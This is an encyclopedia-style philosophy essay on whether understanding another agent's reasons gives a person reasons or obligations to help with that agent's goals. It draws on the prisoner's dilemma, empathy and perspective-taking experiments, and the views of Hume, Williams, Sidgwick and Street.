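# Whether recognising another agent's reasons creates obligations to further their goals

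## The question, its terms and three test cases

To recognise another agent's reasons is to see that one of their goals makes sense, given their situation, beliefs and concerns. Someone with no wish to row across an ocean can read a rower's diary and understand why she wants to do it. Moral philosophers disagree about whether this understanding changes what the reader has reason to do. Some think the reader remains as free to ignore the rower as before. Others think that anyone who grants that she has good reason to row thereby acquires a reason to help her, or at least to keep out of her way, and some of these think there is a duty to do so. The dispute belongs to ethics and the theory of practical reason, which studies what counts for and against acting. It bears on altruism, promises, and how agents with different goals can live alongside one another.

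### Four steps

The question runs several claims together. A person who starts out by understanding a stranger's goal and ends up bound to help with it has taken four steps:

1. I understand your goal.
2. I grant that you have reason to pursue it.
3. I have a reason to help you.
4. I am obliged to help you.

People often recognise another person's reasons without going on to accept an obligation to help. A detective can work out exactly what a poisoner wanted and see nothing in its favour. A chess player can grant that her opponent has excellent reason to attack on the king's side, and treat this as a reason to defend there. Someone who could help a neighbour carry in the shopping has some reason to do it, but nobody would blame her for running to catch her train instead.

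Philosophers disagree about which step fails and what would have to be added to make it hold. Some think reasons belong to particular people, so they locate the failure after the second step. On their view, the rower's reasons give a bystander a reason to act only through something the bystander already wants. Thomas Nagel, in his early work, denied that there is a gap at that point because he held that a real reason is a reason for everyone. Kantian writers appeal to the worth of the person who sets the goal. Other accounts add something further, such as a claim that the person has the authority to make, a favour received or expected, or a good that the two share. Once something like this is added, it is fair to ask whether recognising the person's reasons contributes to the obligation at all.

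### Reasons and obligations

Much depends on which kind of reason the second step grants. A normative reason is "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting in a certain way, whether or not it moves anybody. The quoted phrase is the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's and appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*. A motivating reason is a consideration that does move a person and that she takes to favour what she does. Someone can have a motivating reason for an act without having any normative reason for it. Shakespeare's Othello kills his wife Desdemona because Iago has falsely persuaded him that she is unfaithful. The supposed infidelity motivates him, and his belief in it explains what he does, but nothing justifies the killing. An audience can follow his reasoning without finding any normative reason for what he does.

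Some philosophers would reject all or part of that verdict. In an example of Bernard Williams's, a man orders a gin and tonic and receives a glass of petrol that looks just like one. Objectivists hold that he has no normative reason to drink it, because the facts alone determine what reasons he has. Perspectivists hold that his reasonable but false belief gives him one. If the perspectivists are right, the second step is easy to take, because granting that someone has a reason may require little more than seeing the situation from his point of view. But a reason of that kind seems unlikely to give others a reason to help him act on it, since a bystander who knows what is in the glass has every reason to stop him from drinking it.

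Normative reasons also have weights. If a joke is funny but will embarrass someone at the table, there is a reason to tell it and a reason to keep quiet. Philosophers call such reasons *pro tanto*, meaning that each counts to some extent but a stronger one can defeat it. Someone who acts on the stronger reason is not at fault. An obligation is a requirement that others may blame someone for ignoring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* recounts Margaret Gilbert's test for obligation, in which Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack speeds up until Sue cannot keep pace. Sue is entitled to rebuke him, and Gilbert infers from this that Jack had an obligation to notice and do something about it.

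Michael Bratman, Gilbert's long-standing opponent on this subject, doubts that every shared walk carries such an obligation. Bratman (2008) points out in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* that falsifying an expectation, as a companion who wanders off without warning may do, differs from violating an entitlement. Both sides can accept the test that there is an obligation where rebuke would be in order. The person who may rebuke has what philosophers call standing, the authority to make a claim and to complain if it goes unmet.

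### Reasons for one and reasons for all

Between the second step and the third lies a distinction that Nagel drew in 1970, under the names "subjective" and "objective", and for which Derek Parfit supplied the current terms, "agent-relative" and "agent-neutral", in 1984. It is easiest to see in two principles about happiness:

- Each agent has reason to promote her own happiness. (For every agent *p* and every event *A*: if *A* would make *p* happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.)
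- Each agent has reason to promote anyone's happiness. (For every agent *p* and every event *A*: if *A* would make someone happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.)

The two principles differ only in whether the condition that creates a reason refers back to *p*, the agent who gets that reason. The first principle's condition does, so it yields agent-relative reasons, while the second yields agent-neutral ones.

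Both principles open with "every agent", and this has misled people. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* (2011) compares a similar pair: egoism, on which each of us has reason to promote only our own welfare, and a simple consequentialism, on which each of us has reason to promote the general welfare. Egoism gives each person a different aim, while consequentialism gives everybody the same aim and requires a person to sacrifice her own welfare if the total will rise. So a familiar quick argument for helping others falls short. Consistency does require a person who claims a reason for herself to grant the same kind of reason to anyone in relevantly similar circumstances, but that takes her only as far as the second step, because an egoist can agree that her competitor has every reason to beat her without giving up egoism.

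Agent-relative reasons need not be selfish. The principle "If *A* would make *p*'s friend happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*" is agent-relative, and so are the special reasons parents have to look after their own children. A person with only agent-relative reasons might spend her whole life helping people, but she would have no reason to help whoever happened to turn up.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* entry on agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons calls a reason "essentially shared" if, whenever it is one agent's reason to do something, it is equally a reason for anyone else to promote her doing it. If a man's reason to take a walk were essentially shared, everyone else would have a reason to help him take it. Not all impersonal reasons are essentially shared. That an act would be a violent assault is a reason for anyone not to commit it, and the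 reason refers to nobody in particular, but it does not follow that anyone has a reason to reduce the number of assaults other people commit. For the question of helping, the useful sense of "agent-neutral" is therefore the narrower one, on which it means a reason that anyone has to promote the same thing.

A reason to promote other people's happiness differs from a reason to further their goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* describes a woman absorbed in philosophy who wants to solve the mind-body problem because it is deep and important, and who does not regard the work as benefiting her. Friends who help her because philosophy enriches her life are promoting her well-being, while friends who help simply because she wants a solution are promoting her end. A principle that gave everyone reason to advance anyone's ends would be much broader than one about happiness,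 covering even ends that do nobody any good.

All of this concerns recognising a person's reasons. Recognising her status means treating her as someone who counts and can make claims, whatever her goals. Either can occur without the other. A swindler may read his victim's hopes accurately and see her only as a source of money. Conversely, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a borrower who returns a book on time because he promised to. His duty to the lender does not depend on whether the lender has any sensible use for the book. An argument that starts from status can therefore skip the second step, and if it succeeds, it will apply even to people whose goals are baffling.

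### Coherence and cooperation

Two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each sees where the other wants to go and edges towards her own verge, and they pass. This is coherence, in which the drivers understand and predict each other and keep their plans from clashing, but neither aims to help the other arrive. A mile further on, one of the cars stalls, and the other driver stops to help push it. This is cooperation, which means acting so that another's goal, or a shared one, succeeds, while giving something up or accepting some constraint. The biological meaning also includes giving something up. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) describes cooperators as forgoing some of their own reproductive potential to help one another. That definition has to cover genomes and cells, so it doesn't mention aims. Among agents who have goals, the aim distinguishes a helper from someone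 whose efforts happen to be useful.

People's movements do not always show whether they are acting together. The philosopher John Searle imagines people scattered about a park who run to the same shelter when it starts to rain, mostly without colliding, and then a dance troupe performing exactly the same movements. Only the dancers are acting together. Searle also imagines a man who believes he and someone else are pushing a stalled car together, when the other person is stretching his calves before a run.

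More mutual knowledge is not enough to make people act together either. Bratman imagines two friends walking down Fifth Avenue alongside a stranger. All three keep a similar pace, each does the best she can for her own purposes given what the others are doing, and all of this is common knowledge among them. The friends are still not walking with the stranger. Bratman's later lecture in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* discusses what changes when people do share an intention. If a traveller intends that she and a companion get to Boston together, and knows that he needs help with his luggage, she is under rational pressure to help him, because his getting there is part of what she intends. She is under no such pressure to help a man who merely has a seat on the same plane.

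### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists have a standard model in which coherence and cooperation come apart. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, had colleagues play the game in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story that gave it its name. In the version told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells and invites each to confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both do, both get early parole, and if neither does, both get token sentences. Staying silent is "cooperating" with one's accomplice and confessing is "defecting". With points in place of prison terms, and the row player's score first, a usual set of payoffs is:

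| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting is better either way, so two players who reason like this finish with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. For repeated play, the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* also requires that twice the reward for mutual cooperation be more than the sum of the two unequal payoffs. These payoffs meet that condition (6 against 5), so the pair cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

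Each prisoner can see why the other will confess, and agree that he has good reason to, and the argument for confessing still holds. Both prisoners correctly predict that they will both confess, and neither could do better by changing only his own choice, which makes the outcome a Nash equilibrium.

A strong enough reason to help would change what the players do. A player who cooperates loses 1 or 2 points, depending on what the other does, and the other gains 3 or 4. Suppose both players have an agent-neutral reason to promote points, and weigh each other's points equally with their own. If the other player cooperates, cooperating yields a joint total of 6 rather than 5. If the other defects, it yields 5 rather than 2. Each player therefore cooperates whatever the other does, and the dilemma no longer arises. (This assumes that one person's points are comparable with another's, which the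 original argument does not need.) The dilemma can also arise without selfishness. It requires only that the players' aims differ in the agent-relative way, so two parents who each want what is good for their own children can face it as easily as two thieves.

### A rival, a stranger and a wronged man

Suppose two people apply for a job that only one can get. Each knows how much the other needs the salary and would admit that the other has as good a reason to want the job as she does. Fully helping the other would mean giving up her own chance of getting it, so anyone who thinks that recognising another person's reasons gives one a reason to help has to say how strong that reason is, and whether it amounts to more than a reason to compete fairly. Rivalry is easier to explain for those who think recognition gives no reason to help, but they still have to explain why it would be wrong to hide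 the other applicant's interview letter.

On a train, a stranger tells his companion about an old church organ he is restoring, whose maker he cannot trace. The woman opposite knows which archive has the records. Common-sense morality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, includes a duty to help strangers who are in need and ask for assistance, so long as the burden is not too great. Telling him would take only a minute, but he is not in need as a hungry man is, and he has not asked her. If she says nothing, she may have wronged him, or she may only have been a little unfriendly. Because the burden is so small, the case should make it easier to see any reason to help that comes from recognising his reasons, however slight, and the difference between having that reason and being obliged to act on it.

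A business partner cheated the wronged man out of his savings, and the courts have let the partner go. The man wants to burn down the partner's house, and he asks a listener for the address. Unlike Othello, he has his facts right, and almost anyone who hears the story will sympathise with his wish, but hardly anyone will think the listener should help. It is less clear which of the four steps fails. Perhaps the second does, because an injury does not count in favour of arson at all. Or perhaps the injury does count for something, but the harm to the partner outweighs it. In that case the listener might have a small, outweighed reason to hand over the address. Anyone who finds that absurd must deny either that the wrong gave the man any reason for revenge, or that one person's reasons so readily become another's.

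## Whether understanding a goal already means approving of it

Several philosophers have thought that nobody can understand what another person is after without finding something right in it. This would explain why someone who hears a wronged man's whole story may begin to take his side. If these philosophers are correct, granting that a person has reason to pursue a goal adds little or nothing to understanding it, and even a detective who works out a poisoner's plan has found something right in the poisoner's goal.

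### A king's miscalculation

In the mid-twentieth century, the philosophers Karl Popper and Carl Hempel held that explaining an event, in history as in physics, means deducing it from a general law and the circumstances. Historians often describe their work as putting themselves in the place of the people they study. Hempel accepted that this could give historians ideas, but thought it neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation. A historian who cannot imagine being a paranoid ruler may still use the principles of abnormal psychology to explain what the ruler did.

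In *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957), William Dray objected that this leaves out what people usually want to know when they ask why someone acted. One of his examples is Louis XIV's decision to take military pressure off Holland in the summer of 1688, which freed William of Orange to invade England. The historian G. M. Trevelyan thought it the greatest mistake of Louis's life, and explained it by reconstructing his calculation that if William landed, England would sink into a long civil war while Louis conquered Europe at leisure. A reader needs no law about how kings behave to see that, given what Louis believed and wanted, withdrawing was "the thing to have done".

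That phrase expresses a value judgement, and Dray concluded that such explanations contain an element of appraisal. Besides recording the reasons Louis gave, the historian has to "work" the calculation and see that they would have been good reasons had the situation been as Louis thought. Dray also pointed out that a law about how people behave in a given situation must change once somebody in that situation behaves otherwise, whereas a principle about what to do there can survive, because people sometimes fail to do what they should. The principle still explains the actions of those who followed it.

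The appraisal involved is slight, however. Dray describes a scale. At one end, the reader would have done exactly what the agent did. Further along, she has to consider the agent's peculiar circumstances, then his mistaken beliefs, then purposes she does not share, and finally principles she may find repellent. The explanation still succeeds, "no matter what we think of these". Dray sums this up by saying that the historian must show that the agent had reasons, but need not show that he had reason.

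Hempel later replied that even this much appraisal explains nothing. The fact that withdrawing was the thing to do cannot explain why Louis did it, since people often don't do the thing to do. The historian must add that Louis was a rational agent and that rational agents in such a situation will probably withdraw. She is then describing how Louis was disposed to act and need not endorse anything. But she still needs some standard of what counts as rational, so Hempel's version moves the appraisal without quite removing it. In *Rationalizing Inquiry and Historical Understanding*, Lilian O'Brien takes a position closer to Dray's, arguing that readers of Svetlana Alexievich's literary non-fiction gain one kind of understanding of the people in it only by rationally evaluating their reasons and actions. Yet such an evaluation can be unfavourable, as when a juror weighs a defence carefully and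 rejects it.

### Charity and sympathy

Donald Davidson's principle of charity seems to require more agreement. Suppose an interpreter meets a speaker whose language she does not know. She must know what he believes to work out what he means, and vice versa. Davidson thought she could get started only by assuming that the speaker is right about most things. If he says the same word whenever it rains, she should take it to mean rain rather than suppose that he is always wrong about the weather. In "Mental Events" (1970) Davidson extended the principle to desires, writing that the interpreter tries to find the other person "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", by her own standards of truth and goodness. He meant this as a condition of interpretation, not as advice to be generous, because if nearly all of a creature's apparent beliefs and wants were senseless, an interpreter would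 have no grounds for crediting it with any.

On Davidson's principle of charity, anyone who recognises another person's goals must find most of them worth having, but she need not approve of any particular one, because charity applies to the person's outlook as a whole. To understand the wronged man as wanting revenge, the listener has to credit him with knowing that houses burn and that losing a home hurts. She will also find that he wants food, company and his savings back. This agreement lets her recognise his wish to burn the house, and she can still think it wicked. Some of Davidson's critics would require less agreement. Richard Grandy, in "Reference, Meaning, and Belief" (1973), proposed that an interpreter should prefer to attribute an error she can explain over a truth that the speaker could not have come by. Louis's expectation of an English civil war is an error of that sort.

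Adam Smith had tied understanding to approval two centuries earlier, through shared feeling. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), a spectator imagines himself in another person's situation and compares what he would feel there with what the other person feels. If the two match, the spectator finds the passion suited to its object, which for Smith is the same as approving of it. He compared this with agreement in opinion, since to adopt somebody's opinion is to approve of it. Smith saw a difficulty in the case of a stranger who passes in the street in deep distress, having just heard that his father is dead, because a passer-by can approve of the grief while feeling almost nothing. He answered that the passer-by knows from experience that he would share the grief if he stopped to consider the stranger's situation in full.

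The claim is plausible for complete sympathy, because a person who fully shares an emotion also judges its object in the same way. Most understanding is less complete. The listener can know how angry the wronged man is, and why, and be angry on his behalf, without being angry enough to think arson is justified. Smith expected sympathy with resentment to be incomplete in this way, because a spectator also sympathises with the fears of the person it threatens. A swindler is a simpler counterexample. He approves of none of his victim's hopes, but understanding them better lets him take more from her.

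### Intelligible, justified by their lights, justified

People who say that a goal "makes sense" may mean any of three things, and the view that understanding brings approval owes much of its appeal to switching between these meanings.

A goal is intelligible when one can see what draws the person to it. A man who has sworn off gambling but goes back to the casino acts intelligibly, since anyone can see the attraction, even though he thinks he ought to have stayed at home. A goal is justified by the person's own lights when they should pursue it, given their beliefs, purposes and principles. Louis's withdrawal was justified in this sense, but the gambler's relapse was not. A goal is justified without qualification when the considerations that actually bear on it favour it. Louis's decision fails that test on an objectivist view of reasons, though a perspectivist, who lets reasonable false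 beliefs supply reasons, might judge it more kindly.

An avenger can easily pass the middle test. If he believes that an injury entitles its victim to inflict an equal one, and that the courts have left him no other way to do it, then burning the house follows from his beliefs. The listener can follow this reasoning while rejecting the principle it starts from, and following it is all she needs to do to explain his action in Dray's sense. To grant that he has a normative reason, even an outweighed one, she would have to accept that something in fact counts in favour of the fire. The strength of his anger and the consistency of his reasoning don't settle whether anything does.

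Understanding may still supply some evidence. Dray thought that historians presume people act for sufficient reason, and give up that presumption only when the evidence in a particular case defeats it. He cites a historian of the 1650s who found no logic in the manoeuvres of General Monck and his contemporaries, and left them for psychologists to explain. Dray meant this as a guide to explanation, but it also applies in practice. Someone who has found most people's goals reasonable can expect the next one to be reasonable too. The woman on the train can grant that her fellow passenger has reason to trace the maker of his church organ without first examining the case for restoring such organs. Arson gives us plenty of reason to drop the presumption, which may be why understanding seems to bring approval in friendly cases but not in the avenger's.

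### The need to be understood

In *Empathy and the Value of Humane Understanding*, Olivia Bailey (2022) treats understanding as morally important whether or not it comes with approval. She describes empathy as emotionally charged imaginative perspective-taking. On her account, only empathy provides humane understanding, the direct apprehension that another person's emotions are intelligible. People need others to understand them in this way. Knowing from a textbook that fraud victims are often furious would not meet this need, because it does not involve grasping from the inside how the fraud looks to the victim.

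If Bailey is right, the listener can do something for the wronged man merely by understanding him. He may know that he will never recover the money and still feel alone with his anger until somebody sees why he is so angry. She can understand this and let him know that she does, without giving him the address.

A need of this kind could well give other people a reason to try to understand, and between close friends perhaps an obligation. But someone has this reason before she has recognised anything, and it concerns the other person's emotions more than his goals. This reason may be strongest where the goal deserves no help at all. The man with the organ may have little need for anyone to empathise with his feelings about organ-builders, and would rather be told the name of the archive.

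### Experiments on feeling for someone

Psychologists have tested a separate question, whether understanding another person leads people to help them. They distinguish perspective-taking, the ability to consider the world from someone else's viewpoint, from empathic concern, which covers sympathy, compassion and tenderness towards someone in need. Recognising a person's reasons is closer to perspective-taking.

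The psychologist C. Daniel Batson, who has studied empathic concern for decades, hypothesises in the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) that it produces a motive whose ultimate goal is to increase the other person's welfare. "Ultimate" means that whoever feels the concern wants this for its own sake, not as a way of feeling better or looking good.

Batson and Ahmad (2001), in *Empathy-induced altruism in a prisoner's dilemma II*, gave the hypothesis a severe test. Sixty undergraduate women each played a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, knowing before they chose that the other player had already defected, so they could not hope for cooperation in return. Of the women whom the experimenters had led to feel empathy for the other player, 45% cooperated, compared with 5% of the rest. An earlier experiment by Batson and Moran (1999), in *Empathy-induced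 altruism in a prisoner's dilemma*, also with sixty undergraduate women, had linked empathy to cooperation when players were not told beforehand that the other player had defected.

The participants were few and all women students, so the percentages are a poor guide to people in general, but the gap is wide and self-interest does not explain it. The result also bears on whether understanding leads to helping. Everyone who understood the game could see that the other player had defected because defecting gave the higher payoff. Those who had only that understanding almost always defected too.

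None of this settles whether the women who cooperated had good reason to. Two observers could accept the figures and still disagree about whether the women were generous or dupes. A philosopher who thinks that people's reasons come from their desires could say that the empathisers acquired a reason to help when they acquired the desire to help. On that view, a player who understood the defector equally well but felt nothing for her would not have that reason.

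Empathy is also an unreliable guide to what people have most reason to do. It can lead them to violate norms of equity by favouring one person. Batson and Ahmad (2009), in *Empathy-induced altruism*, conclude that in some social dilemmas it threatens the collective good more than self-interest does. If empathy for one person showed what people had most reason to do, they would be right to favour her at everyone else's expense.

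### Experiments on seeing the other side

Perspective-taking can make people less helpful. Members of a group often believe they deserve more than a fair share of its resources. Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006) found in a series of experiments, reported in *When perspective taking increases taking*, that people who considered the other members' thoughts judged it fair to take less for themselves but then took more. In one experiment, described in the Program on Negotiation's *The Darker Side of Perspective Taking*, participants divided high-quality chocolate chips for a cookie-baking contest. Another, which Nicholas Epley describes in *Be Mindwise*, simulated overfishing in the North Atlantic. Four people each represented a fishing group and knew how many fish had to stay in the sea for the stock to survive. They discussed a fair solution for twenty-five minutes, and then each reported how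 many fish their group would catch the next year. Participants who first considered what each of the others would think fair ended up more distrustful and more selfish, and their stocks collapsed fastest.

Epley and his co-authors call this "reactive egoism": competitors who think about one another's viewpoints expect selfishness and respond selfishly themselves. The effect was weaker in cooperative settings. *Imagine-Self Perspective-Taking and Rational Self-Interested Behavior in a Simple Experimental Normal-Form Game*, a later experiment with 404 participants, found a similar result in a single two-player game. Players told to imagine themselves in the other's place more often reached the outcomes that rational, self-interested players would reach.

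In the 2006 experiments, participants' judgments of what was fair became more favourable to the others, but their behaviour became more selfish. They seem to have granted other people's claims without helping them. This doesn't show that seeing the others' reasons made them selfish, because they may not have seen those reasons at all. According to Epley, fishermen overestimate how selfish other fishermen are, and thinking harder about a mistaken picture makes its consequences worse.

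Epley doubts that imagining someone's viewpoint improves accuracy. In a study of 104 couples, one partner predicted the other's answers to twenty questions about attitudes. Predictions made without special instructions correlated with the real answers at 0.5 and missed by 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Partners who carefully imagined the other's viewpoint did slightly worse, with a correlation of 0.39 and an average error of 1.7. Those who could first ask the questions and listen to the answers nearly halved the error. In *Perspective mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley concluded from 25 experiments that accurate understanding comes from getting another person's perspective rather than imagining it. Someone who tries to imagine another's viewpoint can therefore still fail to recognise their reasons.

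Perspective-taking has a better record in bargaining. Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues (2008), in *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent*, had business students negotiate the sale of a petrol station. The buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum, so they couldn't agree on price alone. But the seller would need a job after a sailing trip and the buyer needed managers, so pairs who discovered this could agree on a lower price plus a job for the seller. In one study of 76 pairs, the researchers told some buyers to think about the seller's interests and purposes, some to think about the seller's feelings, and the rest to concentrate on their own role. Pairs in these groups reached a deal in 76%, 54% and 39% of cases respectively. Only the difference between 76% and 39% was statistically significant.

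A further study had 73 pairs negotiate a job offer with eight issues, some of which mattered more to one side than to the other. Only the recruiters received special instructions. The average scores were:

| Recruiter's instructions | Recruiter's points | Candidate's points | Joint points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on own role | 5,515 | 5,446 | 10,961 |
| Imagine what the candidate feels | 5,092 | 6,619 | 11,711 |
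| Imagine what the candidate is thinking | 6,220 | 5,930 | 12,150 |

Recruiters who imagined the candidate's thoughts did better than recruiters who concentrated on their own role, and their candidates also did better. These recruiters did not need to want the candidate to do well, because knowing what the other side cares about makes it easier to find trades that benefit both. Recruiters who imagined the candidate's feelings helped the candidate and seem to have lost a little themselves, though this loss was not statistically significant. Joint scores also did not differ significantly between recruiters who imagined thoughts and those who imagined feelings, so the study gives only weak support to the idea that imagining thoughts works better.

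Sellers in the petrol-station study also rated, from 1 to 7, how satisfied they were with the way the buyer had treated them. They gave 5.0 to buyers who had concentrated on their own role, 5.7 to those who had thought about the seller's interests, and 6.3 to those who had thought about the seller's feelings. The last group was not reliably better at closing deals. This fits Bailey's suggestion that people value being understood for its own sake, although satisfaction in a classroom exercise is weak evidence of a deep need.

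The economic advantage has not carried over to larger groups. *Measured but Not Induced Perspective-taking Predicts Success in Coalition Formation* (Cantiani, van Beest and Erle, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,446 participants in all. Three players represented transport companies with 4, 3 and 2 tons of freight. Companies that together filled at least 5 tons of a shared truck could divide a 9,000-euro bonus. The experimenters told some of the players with the largest load to consider the others' perspectives, and the rest to focus on their own. Those told to consider the others proposed larger coalitions and offered their partners more, but gained no economic benefit. Players who reported more spontaneous perspective-taking did earn more, perhaps because of other traits that go with the habit. Unlike in the fishery, considering others' viewpoints made people more generous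 here, so its effect seems to depend on the situation and on what people expect of one another.

Evidence about motives helps answer one objection to duties of aid. If every ultimate desire were self-interested, nobody could fulfil a duty to help another person for her own sake. Batson's experiments count against that view. But being able to care about a goal for its own sake does not give anyone a duty to pursue it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* recounts Bishop Joseph Butler's 1726 observation that vengeful people can desire another's harm without seeking their own advantage, but such a desire does not show that they ought to cause that harm.

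## The view that another agent's reasons give me none

On one long-standing view, a person can grant that a stranger has a strong reason to pursue his goal and still have no reason to help him. Philosophers who hold this view can accept Batson's evidence that people are often unselfish. But they think a person who helps has a reason to do so only because of something in her own outlook.

### Hume and Williams on reasons and desires

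David Hume gave the classic argument in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He held that reason traces relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and discovers causes and effects, but that neither kind of discovery moves anyone by itself. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to know what he owes, and someone who learns that fire burns avoids it only if they mind being burned. Reason can correct a desire that rests on a mistake, such as wanting a fruit that turns out to taste foul, and it can show that the chosen means will not work. But a desire that rests on no false belief cannot be contrary to reason, because a desire does not represent anything as true. Hume therefore concluded that it is not contrary to reason to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger".

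In the next sentence he added that it is no more contrary to reason to choose one's own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the least uneasiness. So Hume was not recommending egoism. He thought sympathy was common and gave it a large role in his ethics. On his account, the woman on the train will probably tell the man where to find the organ-builder's records, because most people like to be useful. If she doesn't care, keeping quiet is no error of reasoning.

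Bernard Williams argued in "Internal and External Reasons" (1979) that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead him to it from the motivations he already has. Williams counted desires, loyalties, projects, habits of feeling and dispositions to value things as motivations. He also defined deliberation broadly, to include fitting several aims into one day or imagining an outcome so vividly that one starts to want it. Deliberation also corrects false beliefs, so Williams held that a man who mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to drink it. On this view, people can be wrong about their own reasons and can have reasons they don't know about.

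Williams argued from the way reasons explain actions. If a consideration is a reason for someone, it must be possible for her to act on it, and it would then help to explain what she did. But nothing explains an action unless it connects with some motivation. An "external" reason, one that holds whatever a person's motivations are, could therefore explain her action only if she came to believe in it and the belief moved her. Defenders of external reasons say that she would be moved because she had considered the matter correctly. Williams replied that if her deliberation starts from motivations she already has, the reason was internal all along. If it does not, he could not see why anyone should call the change reasoning rather than conversion.

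In a later paper, "Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame" (1989), Williams imagined a man who treats his wife badly. When somebody tells the man that he has a reason to be nicer to her, he replies that he doesn't care. If nothing in the man's outlook would lead him to care, however well he thought about it, Williams would call him selfish or brutal and wish he were different, but would not say that he had a reason to change.

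Many critics suspect that arguments of this kind depend on using "reason" in two senses. William Frankena made the charge in 1958. Perhaps a moral requirement must come with a normative reason, while only motivating reasons must be able to move anyone. Tilley (2004), in *Justifying Reasons, Motivating Reasons, and Agent Relativism in Ethics*, considers whether this charge succeeds against a close relative of Williams's argument. That argument says that moral requirements give people reasons, that reasons must be able to motivate them, and that motivation comes from interests or desires, so nobody has a moral requirement unconnected with her interests or desires. Tilley replies that "a reason for someone to act" has a single meaning, broader than "a motive" and narrower than "a reason to think that she ought to act". The first two premises are plausible in that sense, so anyone who resists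 the conclusion has to reject a premise. Kant rejected the last one, since he thought that people can be moved by something other than desire. Philippa Foot rejected the first. If she was right, the husband may be morally required to treat his wife better even though he has no reason to, and a person could reach the fourth step without taking the third.

### Sidgwick's egoist

Henry Sidgwick found a similar gap, even though he believed that reason does set ends. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he took it to be self-evident that, from "the point of view" of the universe, one person's good matters no more than anyone else's. He thought that whether this could refute an egoist depended on what the egoist claimed. An egoist who claims that his happiness is good absolutely, as part of what is good overall, must admit that an equal amount of somebody else's happiness is just as good. But if he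 claims only that he ought to seek his own happiness, no argument can lead him from that claim to caring about other people's.

Sidgwick did not think this more careful egoist was confused. He wrote that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and that each person is concerned with the quality of her own life in a way that she is not concerned with the lives of others. He could not see how to prove that this distinction should make no difference to what a person ultimately has reason to seek. This left him with two principles, egoism and universal benevolence. Both seemed rational to him, but they conflict whenever duty and interest diverge, unless something like divine reward brings them together.

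Sidgwick's argument supports the gap between the second and third steps less fully than Hume's does. Sidgwick believed that everyone has a reason to promote the happiness of strangers, but denied that anyone could argue a consistent egoist into accepting this. He also noticed that someone could similarly ask the egoist why he should give up a pleasure today for a greater one next year. Nagel's early attack on egoism develops this parallel between other times and other people.

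### An emperor who makes no mistake

Sharon Street, a philosopher at New York University, accepts the most uncomfortable consequence of the Humean position. She is a constructivist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), constructivists hold that normative truths do not depend on facts "independent of what rational agents would agree to" under specified conditions. Hopster's *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity* (2017) explains that, on Street's version, a person's judgement that she has a reason is correct if it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of all her judgements about reasons, combined with the non-normative facts. In Hopster's example, Laura believes that nobody should order endangered species, but she orders bluefin tuna without knowing that it is one. She is mistaken by her own standards, and a friend who knows about the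 tuna can tell her so.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula who values torturing people for fun. He has all the facts and a good imagination, and reflection would expose no inconsistency in his values that could be used to correct him. Sharon Street accepts that he has a reason to torture and is not mistaken in thinking so. On her view, he also has no reason to spare his victims. He can explain why they want to escape and agree that they have excellent reason to, because each person's reasons depend on that person's own standpoint.

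Most people who ignore others' reasons are nothing like Caligula. The Bates Student's *Street Explains the Difference Between “Me” and “Not Me”* recounts an everyday example from a talk by Street. Victoria, a hiker, has broken her leg. Three people are nearby: Karyn, who wants to help; Serena, who does not want to help and walks away; and Sadie, who is amused and wants to make the pain worse. All three may understand Victoria equally well. Serena may know that Victoria needs a splint, predict that she will call out, and step carefully around her on the path. Serena's plans do not clash with Victoria's, but she does not help her. The Humean view leads one to expect this coherence without cooperation when people understand one another but do not care. Understanding need not bring even coherence, since knowing where Victoria hurts helps Sadie to hurt her more.

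The avenger is an easier case for the Humean. His desire to burn down his partner's house gives the listener no reason to hand over the address, not even a slight one that other reasons outweigh, unless something in her own outlook favours doing it. But if she hates the partner and would enjoy the fire, she has some reason to help, which only her other concerns can outweigh.

### Whether the stranger's need counts for those who don't care

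On Williams's account, Victoria's broken leg is a reason for Karyn to stop, but it may not be one for Serena. Most people would say it is a reason for anyone to stop.

Humeans usually reply that very few people are like Serena. She may walk on because she is in a hurry and has not pictured what a night on the mountain would be like. If picturing it would move her, she already has a reason to go back, even if she denies it. Hopster adds that humans share most of their evolutionary history and many of their needs, so their judgements about reasons overlap widely. Most people therefore have real reasons to help, but these reasons are contingent, and a person who could not be brought to care would not have them.

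This reply gives the expected verdict about nearly everyone, but it can seem to do so for the wrong reason, since Karyn thinks about the leg, not about her own compassion. A Humean can accept that and say that her compassion makes the leg a reason for her without being the reason itself, though this doesn't resolve the disagreement about Serena.

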